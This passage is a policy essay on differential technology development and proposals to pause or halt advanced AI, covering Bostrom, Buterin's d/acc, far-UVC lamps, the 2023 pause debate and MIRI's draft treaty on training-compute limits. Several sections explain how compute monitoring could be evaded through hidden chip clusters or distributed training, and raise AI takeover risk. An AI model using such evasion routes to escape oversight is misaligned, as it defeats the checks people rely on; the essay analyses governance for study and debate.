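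Inventions could have come in a different order. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, he argues, they would have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Some inventions do depend on earlier ones, as telescopes depended on clear glass. But many develop slowly and independently, and some go unused for a long time. Sandberg's example is the semaphore, a system for sending messages over long distances by visible signals. France built the first large network in the 1790s, nearly two centuries after the telescope was invented.

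Bostrom concedes that the principle makes little sense in his original urn metaphor, where the color of every ball is a surprise. People can choose to draw the white balls first only if they have some clue to the colors. He suggests imagining balls with different textures that are clues to their colors, and strings connecting some of the balls, so pulling one out drags others along.

Defenses have a great advantage over bans because one laboratory may be enough to invent a vaccine, whereas one capable actor can make a ban fail by ignoring it. Sandberg describes this as the unilateralist's curse turning into a blessing. Suppose ten foundations independently consider a good proposal for a vaccine, and each has only a 20% chance of recognizing its value. The chance that at least one of them pays for it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. According to Premise 2, partial controls always leave someone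 free to act, which is helpful in this case. After the vaccine is invented, though, many other people still have to make it, buy it and take it.

### What a shorter gap is worth

Suppose that once a dangerous technology exists, there is a 2% chance of catastrophe each year until a defense is in place. The chance of a catastrophe during a gap of n years is then 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 33% for 20 years and about 10% for 5 years. Shortening the gap from 20 years to 5 would therefore remove more than two thirds of the danger, even if people could not prevent the technology.

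The result is the same whether they shorten the gap by delaying the weapon fifteen years, finishing the defense fifteen years sooner, or doing some of each.

The yearly danger may not be constant, however. A new weapon is often hard to use at first, so suppose the danger rises steadily from zero to 4% a year over the twenty years. The chance of catastrophe over the whole gap is still about 33%, but over the first five years it is only about 2.5%, so shortening the gap is worth even more. The danger could instead be greatest in the first years, if a government with a new weapon is tempted to attack before its rivals catch up. People might then need the defense before the weapon exists.

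The calculation also assumes that the defense works completely. If it only halves the danger, to 1% a year, and nobody improves on it, the chance of catastrophe over the next eighty years is 55%.

### Sorting technologies by their effect on risk

*Differential technology development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, turned Bostrom's principle into advice for people who fund and regulate research. Most earlier work on responsible innovation had tried to improve one technology at a time. Sandbrink and his colleagues looked at how technologies affect each other. They proposed delaying those that increase risk and giving priority to three types that reduce it, which Sandberg, who was one of the coauthors, explains as follows:

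- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. For example, electronic locks on nuclear weapons prevent anyone from arming them without a code.
- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology unchanged but reduce the harm it does. New encryption methods can protect secrets from quantum computers, which will be able to break most current encryption.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal plant.

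The nuclear locks also show why timing matters within a single project. The United States introduced them in the 1960s, after it had built thousands of weapons. Many officers resented them, and by one account the military set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often do little good if engineers add them late.

Government officials, charitable foundations and companies would carry out this plan, mainly through research grants and regulations. Refusing a grant is hardly coercive, and a rule that delays a product coerces its maker but not the public. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) presents a somewhat stronger version of the plan, which recommends that people "delay or halt" technologies that increase risk. Halting a technology would take more enforcement than delaying it, and would again raise the problem of the one actor who ignores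 the rule.

Sandberg would rather concentrate on speeding up protection. He reviewed past attempts to ban technologies, from margarine to file sharing, and found none that was completely effective. Bans tended to work when the technology needed large, visible equipment, when few people wanted it, or when one authority could make and enforce the decision. But he found that research and commerce are easier to restrict than the technologies themselves, because most researchers and companies want to stay within the law. A ban that only criminals ignore could therefore still delay a technology a great deal.

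Solar power is Sandberg's best evidence that people can speed up a technology deliberately. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so after ten doublings a panel costs about 11% of what it did originally. Governments that subsidized expensive early panels therefore helped make later ones cheap for everyone. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program probably each brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg considers them poor models because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race.

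### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed his own version, called "d/acc", in 2023. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes it as a variation on Bostrom's idea that emphasizes speeding up defense more than slowing down offense.

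Buterin also adds the political condition that protection should not give more power to central authorities. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) objects to Bostrom's "freedom tag", arguing that central authorities are often the source of the danger. One of his examples is risky virus research, funded by several governments, that may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

He thinks free societies do best where defense is easy. His earlier essay gave the example of Switzerland, which is hard to invade. Where attack is easy, he expects either constant danger or a permanent ruler who came to power by offering protection. If he is right, making defense easier reduces the risk of both tyranny and catastrophe, and the two goals that conflict according to premise 4 would often require the same work.

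Buterin is less hopeful about slowing technology down. He counts nuclear nonproliferation as a success so far, but believes such efforts cannot last forever in a world that isn't totalitarian, because whoever cheats will get ahead. He also thinks that technology has done so much good that any delay does harm.

Almost anyone can take part in his plan, including entrepreneurs, volunteers and donors who support open-source projects. At first it involved practically no coercion. Critics replied that speeding up defenses would not be enough if dangerous AI were only a few years away, so in 2025 he added two measures. One would make people legally liable for harm that AI does. This might include the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses in an attack, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

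If Buterin concluded that liability was too weak, he would require a special chip in industrial AI hardware. The hardware would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. These bodies could reduce the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two by withholding their signatures. This would coerce the owners of data centers, but not the owners of ordinary laptops. He regards both measures as temporary, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

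### Ultraviolet light against airborne disease

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 to show what a well-defended society might be like. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. This is enough to make the disease disappear within two months.

An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. If that number would otherwise be R, people have to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of the infections. When R is 3, that is more than two thirds, which they can achieve by combining several imperfect defenses.

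Germicidal ultraviolet light is one such defense. Hospitals have used ultraviolet lamps for decades to damage the genetic material of airborne germs so that they can't multiply. The usual wavelength, 254 nanometers, also harms skin and eyes, so engineers aim the lamps across the upper part of a room, where air circulates past them. Newer lamps produce "far-UVC" light at about 222 nanometers. Proteins absorb this light so strongly that very little gets through the dead outer layer of the skin or the surface of the eye, so the lamps can shine directly into an occupied room. The light can still pass through viruses and bacteria because they are so small.

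The lamps work without anyone knowing which virus is in the air, whether somebody engineered it, or who released it. By contrast, a vaccine maker has to identify a new virus first, and the police would have to identify the attacker.

The lamps clean air very well. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported that far-UVC removed about 98% of live airborne bacteria in a room-sized test chamber. In 2024 Manuela Buonanno and colleagues reported that it reduced infectious airborne virus by 99.8% in a room at Columbia University where staff were cleaning mouse cages.

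There is less evidence that ultraviolet lamps keep people healthy. During a measles epidemic in 1941, William Wells and colleagues found that about 13% of susceptible children caught the disease in Philadelphia-area classrooms with conventional ultraviolet lamps, compared with about 54% in classrooms without them. Later school trials found much less benefit, probably because children also infected each other outside the classroom. In 2025 Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues published a randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet light in the common areas of four Australian care homes. The main comparison showed no statistically significant reduction in respiratory infections, though a secondary analysis suggested a reduction of about 12%.

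So the lamps would probably have to cover most of the places where people gather. Far-UVC lamps also produce small amounts of ozone, which can react with other chemicals in the air to form fine particles, so rooms would still need ventilation. A government could require clean air through its building code, as it already requires fire exits. Such a rule would be coercive, but it wouldn't give officials information about anyone.

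### Separating safe research from dangerous research

Von Neumann doubted that governments could separate dangerous research from the rest, or keep it secret for more than about five years. Enriching uranium with lasers, Bostrom's clearest example of research to avoid, is a good test of those doubts.

In the 1990s the Australian company Silex Systems developed a laser process for enriching uranium, and in 2001 the American and Australian governments classified it. Key details are still secret twenty-five years later, and the secrecy has not stopped other work with lasers. Sandberg thinks American secrecy orders on patents have generally been effective, and that they reduced further invention even after officials lifted them. Secrecy may not be the only reason laser enrichment hasn't spread, because many countries have tried it and found it difficult. Still, the details have stayed secret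 far longer than the half decade von Neumann predicted.

Officials knew which research was dangerous enough to classify, but they allowed it to continue because they wanted a new source of reactor fuel. Global Laser Enrichment, partly owned by Silex, is working toward a commercial plant in Kentucky.

Biology supports von Neumann better. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to find out which mutations health officials should watch for, but the same list of mutations might help someone make a pandemic virus, so nobody could have separated the useful information from the dangerous information. An American advisory board asked the teams to leave out important details, then changed its mind after they revised their papers, and journals published the work in 2012.

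Differential development, however, requires people to choose between projects, not to divide every experiment in two. Sandberg suggests working on universal vaccines that would protect against a whole class of viruses. Ultraviolet lamps could also reduce the spread of flu, and developing them doesn't require anyone to make the virus more contagious. A government that funded these projects but not the ferret experiments would be following the principle, even though the underlying biology overlaps.

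Choosing between projects can also be hard. Nielsen finds that well-informed people often call a technology obviously defensive or obviously offensive, but disagree about which. A missile shield protects a country's cities, but it could make the country more willing to strike first, because its enemy's retaliation would do less damage. Even a vaccine could help an attacker who gave it only to his own side. Nielsen worries that funders will do harm by misclassifying projects, and he recommends that people from different backgrounds regularly reassess them.

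### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to any attempt to steer invention. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Experts can miss what matters. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how to make surfaces that did not reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that officials told Ufimtsev the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth aircraft. If military censors missed the value of this work, the staff of a research foundation will make mistakes too.

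But some effects are easy to foresee. Sandberg thinks prediction is more reliable when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. Physicists knew long before the first nuclear explosion that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. Cryptographers worked out in the 1990s how a large quantum computer could break common kinds of encryption, and the United States published its first standards for resistant methods in 2024, before anyone had built a computer large enough. Even this may be too late for some secrets, which need protection years before such a computer exists because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later.

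*Differential technology development* also argues that the principle can help after a harmful technology has spread widely. Refrigerators and spray cans had used chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, for decades before governments agreed in 1987 to reduce them. Chemical companies developed substitutes, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Late action worked because the damage built up gradually, but it would help much less against a virus that could kill a billion people the first time someone released it.

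### When attack stays cheaper

Defending against some attacks may always cost much more than carrying them out. A terrorist with a nuclear bomb needs to reach only one city, while a government has to protect all of them. Bostrom suggests that technology may never provide adequate protection against nuclear explosions.

In other cases the advantage can shift. Suppose a computer program has ten security flaws. Attackers and defenders are equally likely to find any given flaw, independently of each other, and the defenders repair every flaw they find. The attackers succeed if they find a flaw the defenders missed.

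| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attackers succeed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 99% | 9% |

When both sides get better tools, attackers benefit at first, but defenders eventually find nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in 2019. It suggests that people should sometimes try to get through the dangerous period, when attackers have the advantage, quickly rather than stop at its start. The pattern depends on flaws being limited in number and permanently repairable, which is roughly true of a finished program but not of a city or a human body.

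Disease is somewhere in between. Nobody can repair every weakness in the immune system, but clean air would reduce the spread of many viruses at once. An attacker could still choose a germ that spreads through food or by touch, so a country would need several kinds of defense.

### Paying for protection

Markets provide safety well when customers can see the danger and bear it themselves. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, the plane never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft.

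Customers pay much less for protection that mostly benefits other people. If an office owner installs ultraviolet lamps, some of the benefit goes to employees' families and to everyone those relatives would have infected. The owner can't charge them for it. Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that the makers of COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He thought Buterin's original essay never explained how to make safety more profitable.

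Economists' usual remedy is to tax the harm. Nielsen suggests a "danger tax" on AI companies, similar to a carbon tax. He notes, however, that future harms are harder to price than immediate ones, and that some of these companies' products also benefit the public.

Buterin has worked on ways to pay for the protection directly, including quadratic funding, in which a central fund adds to people's donations. Under the basic formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the donations. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100. If a hundred people give $1 each, it gets (100 × 1)^2, or $10,000. The formula favors wide support because it suggests that a project benefits many people. Buterin acknowledges that this can become a popularity contest that neglects useful but obscure work.

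His newer proposal, "deep funding", asks jurors easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a particular result. Competing AI models estimate the answers to thousands of similar questions, and the system gives the most weight to the models whose answers best match the jurors'.

These schemes are small compared with the problem. A government that wanted lamps in every school would probably have to buy them with taxes, which are another mild and familiar form of coercion.

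### Time without policing everyone

When a good defense is possible, the first three premises could all be true and nobody would have to choose between catastrophe and surveillance. Someone would build the dangerous technology (premise 1), and only worldwide coercion could have stopped them. But stopping them would matter less, because the technology would do much less harm.

Some defenses, however, involve watching people. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help governments enforce necessary rules. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Health monitoring can be more or less intrusive. Scientists can detect an outbreak by testing a city's sewage without learning who is ill, but testing a single house's drain would reveal a good deal about the family living there. In Buterin's story, cryptography prevents anyone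 from using the air testers' data for other purposes.

The principle also can't solve a problem that never ends. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 2% a year and no one ever develops a defense, the chance of catastrophe over a century is about 87%. Delaying the weapon by ten years reduces this only to about 84%. Bostrom accepts this limit but still thinks a short delay can be worthwhile.

For a weapon that anyone could make from common materials and that nobody could defend against, Nielsen suspects that the only sensible strategy is for people never to learn how to make it. That would mean permanently restricting some scientific knowledge, and he does not know how a free society could do this.

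## The argument applied to stopping advanced AI

People now use the four premises most often in debates about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this far too short and called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. He expects that a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people at every mental task, would kill everyone.

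That September, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate about pausing AI. Two opponents of a pause, Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose, argued that stopping AI for a long time could lead to worldwide tyranny.

### A pause and a police state

Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, was undecided about a brief pause. His target was an indefinite one, and he argued roughly as follows:

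1. A temporary pause may become indefinite, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. In 2011 Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that grew into a permanent phase-out.
2. A country that broke the pause could become immensely rich. Governments cannot even get rid of tax havens, which offer a much smaller reward.
3. Computers and algorithms keep improving, so training an advanced AI will eventually be cheap.
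4. Once someone has trained one, other people can copy it, perhaps onto ordinary computers.
5. Governments would therefore have to stop research on algorithms, much of which small groups do and publish freely. This would probably take a global police state.

For the third step, he used the human brain as a benchmark. By one estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, and a thirty-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds. That suggests people could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Making hardware more expensive would not help for long, because the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban raised the price by 1,000%, it would fall back to its earlier level in seven to ten years.

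Barnett accepted that a police state could be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think anyone had shown that one was.

The argument's weak point is timing. The police would need to watch ordinary people only once training becomes cheap, and Barnett himself wrote of a pause lasting more than a few decades. The brain shows that some process can learn this efficiently, but not when people will discover one.

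Zach Stein-Perlman replied that governments and voters would give up a pause long before they accepted totalitarianism, so campaigning for a pause does little to make totalitarianism more likely. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. National dictatorships are therefore common, but a pause would need a worldwide one. If Stein-Perlman is right, however, an indefinite pause would fail. Barnett had said that people could read his argument either as a prediction that a pause would fail or as a warning about what success would require.

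David Manheim objected that advocates did not want to stop everything. He favored strict rules for dangerous systems until their developers could show the systems were safe, and he wanted governments to build a "stop button" before they knew whether they would need it. Another commenter expected a long halt to depend mostly on strong norms and on monitoring specialized hardware, without a police state.

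Greg Colbourn thought a taboo might be enough to stop advanced AI, as it has been for human cloning, because countries do not need policing to keep them from suicide. Barnett doubted this. Well-funded companies are already trying to build advanced AI, and few people are disgusted by chatbots. The rewards would be greater and come sooner than those of cloning, and one success could be copied endlessly. Colbourn's argument also works only if governments agree that the danger is real, and Barnett expected that a dangerous AI might look safe.

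### Belrose's dilemma

Belrose, who led research at the nonprofit EleutherAI on how AI models work internally, thought a pause would backfire whether or not the whole world joined.

If only some countries paused, she expected research to move to countries with looser rules or to go underground. Chips would also keep improving. At the recent rate, computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, so it would be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all the added computing power at once, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct its mistakes. Safety researchers would have had only old models to study during the pause.

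She feared that the global government needed to enforce a worldwide pause would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. She did not develop this point and referred readers to Barnett.

Most of the replies disputed Belrose's view that researchers were already doing well at alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. One critic answered that developers can shape how a model behaves in training without knowing what goals a far more capable system would form. This disagreement matters to the argument about tyranny because someone who thinks advanced AI will probably be safe has little reason to accept even a small political risk to stop it.

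Her prediction of a sudden jump assumes that chips improve during the pause. An agreement could limit chip research too, but that would require wider controls. Her worry about old models has also become less serious, because if a pause began today, researchers could study much better models than GPT-4.

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a post written the following month, argues that heavy regulation can stop progress in one industry while the rest of society carries on. No American nuclear reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. That would have surprised someone in 1978, and it happened without a police state. But power companies could burn coal and gas instead, and AI may have no comparable substitute.

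### "The future of AI is already written"

Barnett later cofounded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares civilization to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

Their evidence includes independent inventions. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminum without knowing of each other's work. Their evidence also includes isolated civilizations. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies, although their society had developed separately from Spain's for more than 10,000 years.

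Like Bell and Gray's race for the telephone patent, these cases provide little evidence about what happens when people try to prevent a technology. Even the convergence was incomplete. Mesoamericans made small wheeled figures but no carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

Barnett and colleagues discuss cases of restraint. They say that countries could hold back nuclear power because other fuels work about as well, and that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. But they think people cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Their examples include nuclear weapons, the printing press and strong encryption, which the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s.

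This claim is better than the slogan because it specifies which technologies cannot be stopped. Nuclear weapons fit it only partly. They offer an enormous military advantage, yet most of the thirty or so governments that explored them never built any. Encryption fits well, since anyone could copy the software over the internet. A finished AI model can be copied the same way, but the equipment for training a new one is more like a uranium plant.

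Barnett and colleagues also allow that people can delay a technology. In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Even if advanced AI is inevitable, ten years could be enough to prepare. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) rejects the essay's determinism and argues that people can change which technologies come first. He is himself a cofounder of an AI company, Workshop Labs.

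The essay also argues that full automation would be good, and it ends with a job advertisement. The authors' commercial interest does not make them wrong, but it is relevant when judging their claim that resistance is futile.

### Slowing AI as ordinary restraint

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, had made the opposite case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), before the pause debate began. She noted that people who feared a machine would seize control of the world often planned to build a safer one first. She thought that trying to stop anyone from building the dangerous machine was at least as natural.

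According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the essay, Grace mainly objected that people in AI had come to treat slowing down as unthinkable without examining the idea. They were extraordinarily ambitious about building AI, but gave up on restraint as soon as somebody said that coordination was hard. Grace argued that societies often slow valuable work for the sake of safety, as they do in medical research. Much of what she had in mind, such as persuading researchers and funders to stop pushing AI forward, involves no police.

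Grace also questioned whether competition always makes it sensible to race. Suppose two laboratories can each hurry or be careful. If both hurry, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that ruins everyone. If only one hurries, that laboratory is sure to finish first, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If both are careful, the chance is 5%. A laboratory scores 100 points for finishing first and nothing if there is a catastrophe. The table shows one laboratory's expected score, depending on how bad it would be for the rival to finish first.

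| If the rival finishes first | Both hurry | Only the rival hurries | Only this laboratory hurries | Neither hurries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 80 points | 63 | 64 | 80 | 85.5 |
| Worth 50 points | 52.5 | 40 | 80 | 71.25 |

In the first row, the laboratory does better by being careful whatever its rival does. In the second row, it does better by hurrying, so it and its rival are in a prisoner's dilemma that only an enforceable agreement can solve. A developer's fear of its rival can therefore matter as much as its estimate of the danger.

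People can also work on slowing AI and making it safer at the same time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports considerable effort toward restraint but rejects the view that safety researchers should abandon technical work to pursue it.

### A draft treaty

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a detailed plan for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI systems.

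Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The treaty would also limit how many AI chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

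| Activity | Free of monitoring | Allowed with monitoring | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 operations | 10^22 to 10^24 | More than 10^24 |
| Further training of an existing model | Up to 10^22 | 10^22 to 10^23 | More than 10^23 |
| Owning connected AI chips | Up to 16 H100s or the equivalent | More than 16, at a declared site | More than 16 anywhere else |

These limits are strict. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models using more than 10^25 operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement (2026). The treaty would let people run those models but would forbid anyone to train comparable ones. Developers could get special permission for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

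The limit on chips would affect few private individuals, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have the computing power of roughly 50 to 160 home computers. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters. Companies could keep their data centers, while owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely.

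American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any monitored training run in writing before it began. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical staff could examine the model during training and order a pause. At other times, inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would help show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

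A coalition member that suspected a secret site could request a "challenge inspection". The country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its only members at the start would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on both countries' spies, and on whistleblowers, to make up for this.

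The penalties begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a site developing superintelligence, whether or not its government had signed. A member could withdraw after a year's notice, and during that year the others could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

### Who would be watched

The treaty would also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. The coalition would monitor some of this research and ban the rest. Members could not let anyone fund, teach or publish the banned research.

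Restricting research is a large departure from the 1946 plan for uranium, which was meant to control the metal so that it would be unnecessary to control scientists. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think it is unavoidable, because better algorithms would let people do the same training with fewer chips.

To enforce the ban, governments could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, or one person in 119,000 worldwide. Monitoring all of them would be intrusive, but it would not be mass surveillance. Many more people would be monitored if governments included employees of the main hardware companies, who number about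 a million, or everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI, who may number tens of millions.

The research ban is the part of the plan most likely to become repressive. The American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used the law to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. An official with such powers could threaten a critic whose research was harmless but hard to distinguish from the forbidden kind.

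They acknowledge that governments could abuse parts of the treaty, and propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their main reply is that building superintelligence would be worse for freedom. If it obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good answer to someone who assumes doing nothing preserves liberty, but it is less convincing to someone who, like Barnett in 2023, expects many competing AI systems and ordinary regulation.

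### Chips as a choke point

A halt could begin with a few companies because advanced AI needs specialized chips that are very hard to make. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Two or three companies make most of the special memory the chips need. China is building its own supply chain, but nobody could easily build one in secret.

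Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data center with 100,000 H100s, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At a realistic speed, 1,000 hidden chips could carry out 10^24 operations, the most the treaty allows, in about twelve days, so the treaty would depend on informers as well as satellites.

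Developers can also spread training over many sites. Normally the chips exchange results constantly, so they must be close together and have very fast connections. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes, which greatly reduces the traffic between them. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model this way on three continents, using roughly 6 × 10^22 operations. Each machine had eight H100s, half the proposed limit. The treaty would count chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to discover that the chips were connected.

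Downloadable models also weaken the choke point, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. The best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones.

Because the lag is so short, a pause by American companies alone would not delay advanced AI for long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. But the companies that publish the best downloadable models also need large numbers of chips to train them, so a worldwide limit on training would stop new models of this kind. It would not affect the models already published, and more are published each month that passes without an agreement.

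Finally, running a model may become as dangerous as training one, and it is much harder to check what an existing AI is working on than to check whether chips are training a new one. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI development before AI could do much of the research needed to improve itself, because governments would otherwise need more invasive controls. AI may be close to that point or past it. Scher and colleagues noted that by 2025 some major technology companies were saying that AI wrote a substantial part of their code.

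### How long the choke point would last

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 operations to train today, and that better algorithms reduce this threefold every year. After five years it would take

10^25 / 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^22 operations.

Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could own without monitoring, would need about twenty years to do the training today. Five years from now, the same chips could do it in a month.

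The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from five to fourteen. This makes a large difference:

| Time for the computation to halve | Operations needed after five years | Time until it takes only 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5 × 10^23 | 12 years |
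| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 4 × 10^22 | 6 years |
| 5 months | 2 × 10^21 | 4 years |

At 10^22 operations, the treaty would no longer require the training to be monitored. Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold.

The pace may also have increased. In explaining how it chose its limits, MIRI's team wrote that the trend in more recent data appears to be much faster than threefold a year, though it had not yet published that analysis. This is a good reason not to rely on the slowest row of the table.

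Governments could enforce a pause of a year or two mainly by watching data centers and chip factories, even if algorithms kept improving at the threefold rate. After six months at that rate, sixteen chips would still need more than eleven years to train the dangerous model. After two years, they would need a little over two years.

A permanent ban is much harder. If the computation needed keeps falling, it will eventually drop below any limit that governments set. They would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. Even if the capability takes 10^27 operations today, a hundred times as many, that adds only about four years.

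Slowing the research helps more. Suppose the treaty's restrictions only partly work, and the computation needed still falls by a factor of 1.3 each year. It would then take about 26 years to fall from 10^25 to 10^22, compared with six at the threefold rate. So governments can choose between monitoring thousands of researchers soon and millions of computer owners later.

There may also be a minimum amount of computing power that advanced AI needs, however good the algorithms get. If that minimum is well above what ordinary computers can provide, a permanent ban might never need to cover the computers in people's homes. Barnett's comparison with the brain is a reason to think the minimum is not very high, but nobody knows what it is.

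### Proposals in late 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

*Reason* magazine argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would apply to systems people already use. This is a serious objection to a law that bans AI systems by their traits, because legislators have to describe a danger that does not yet exist, and existing products may fit the description. MIRI's limits on computation are crude, but a developer can tell in advance whether a training run would break them. Even if *Reason* is right, an overly broad ban is a different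 problem from surveillance, because the government could enforce the ban against AI companies without watching their customers.

By November, Casar was calling a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The ban would leave most products alone, but it could be harder to enforce than a limit on training, because inspectors would have to look much further into a company's work to know what its models were doing all day.

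The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. *Newsweek* reported that in early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban.

A national law would not bind China. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

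This is far milder than MIRI's treaty, and governments could agree to all of it without counting chips, which makes it easier to sign but also to evade. Independent checks could still be useful practice for a stricter agreement, and MIRI proposes starting with voluntary disclosure and joint tests of ways to verify compliance. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee called for in September.
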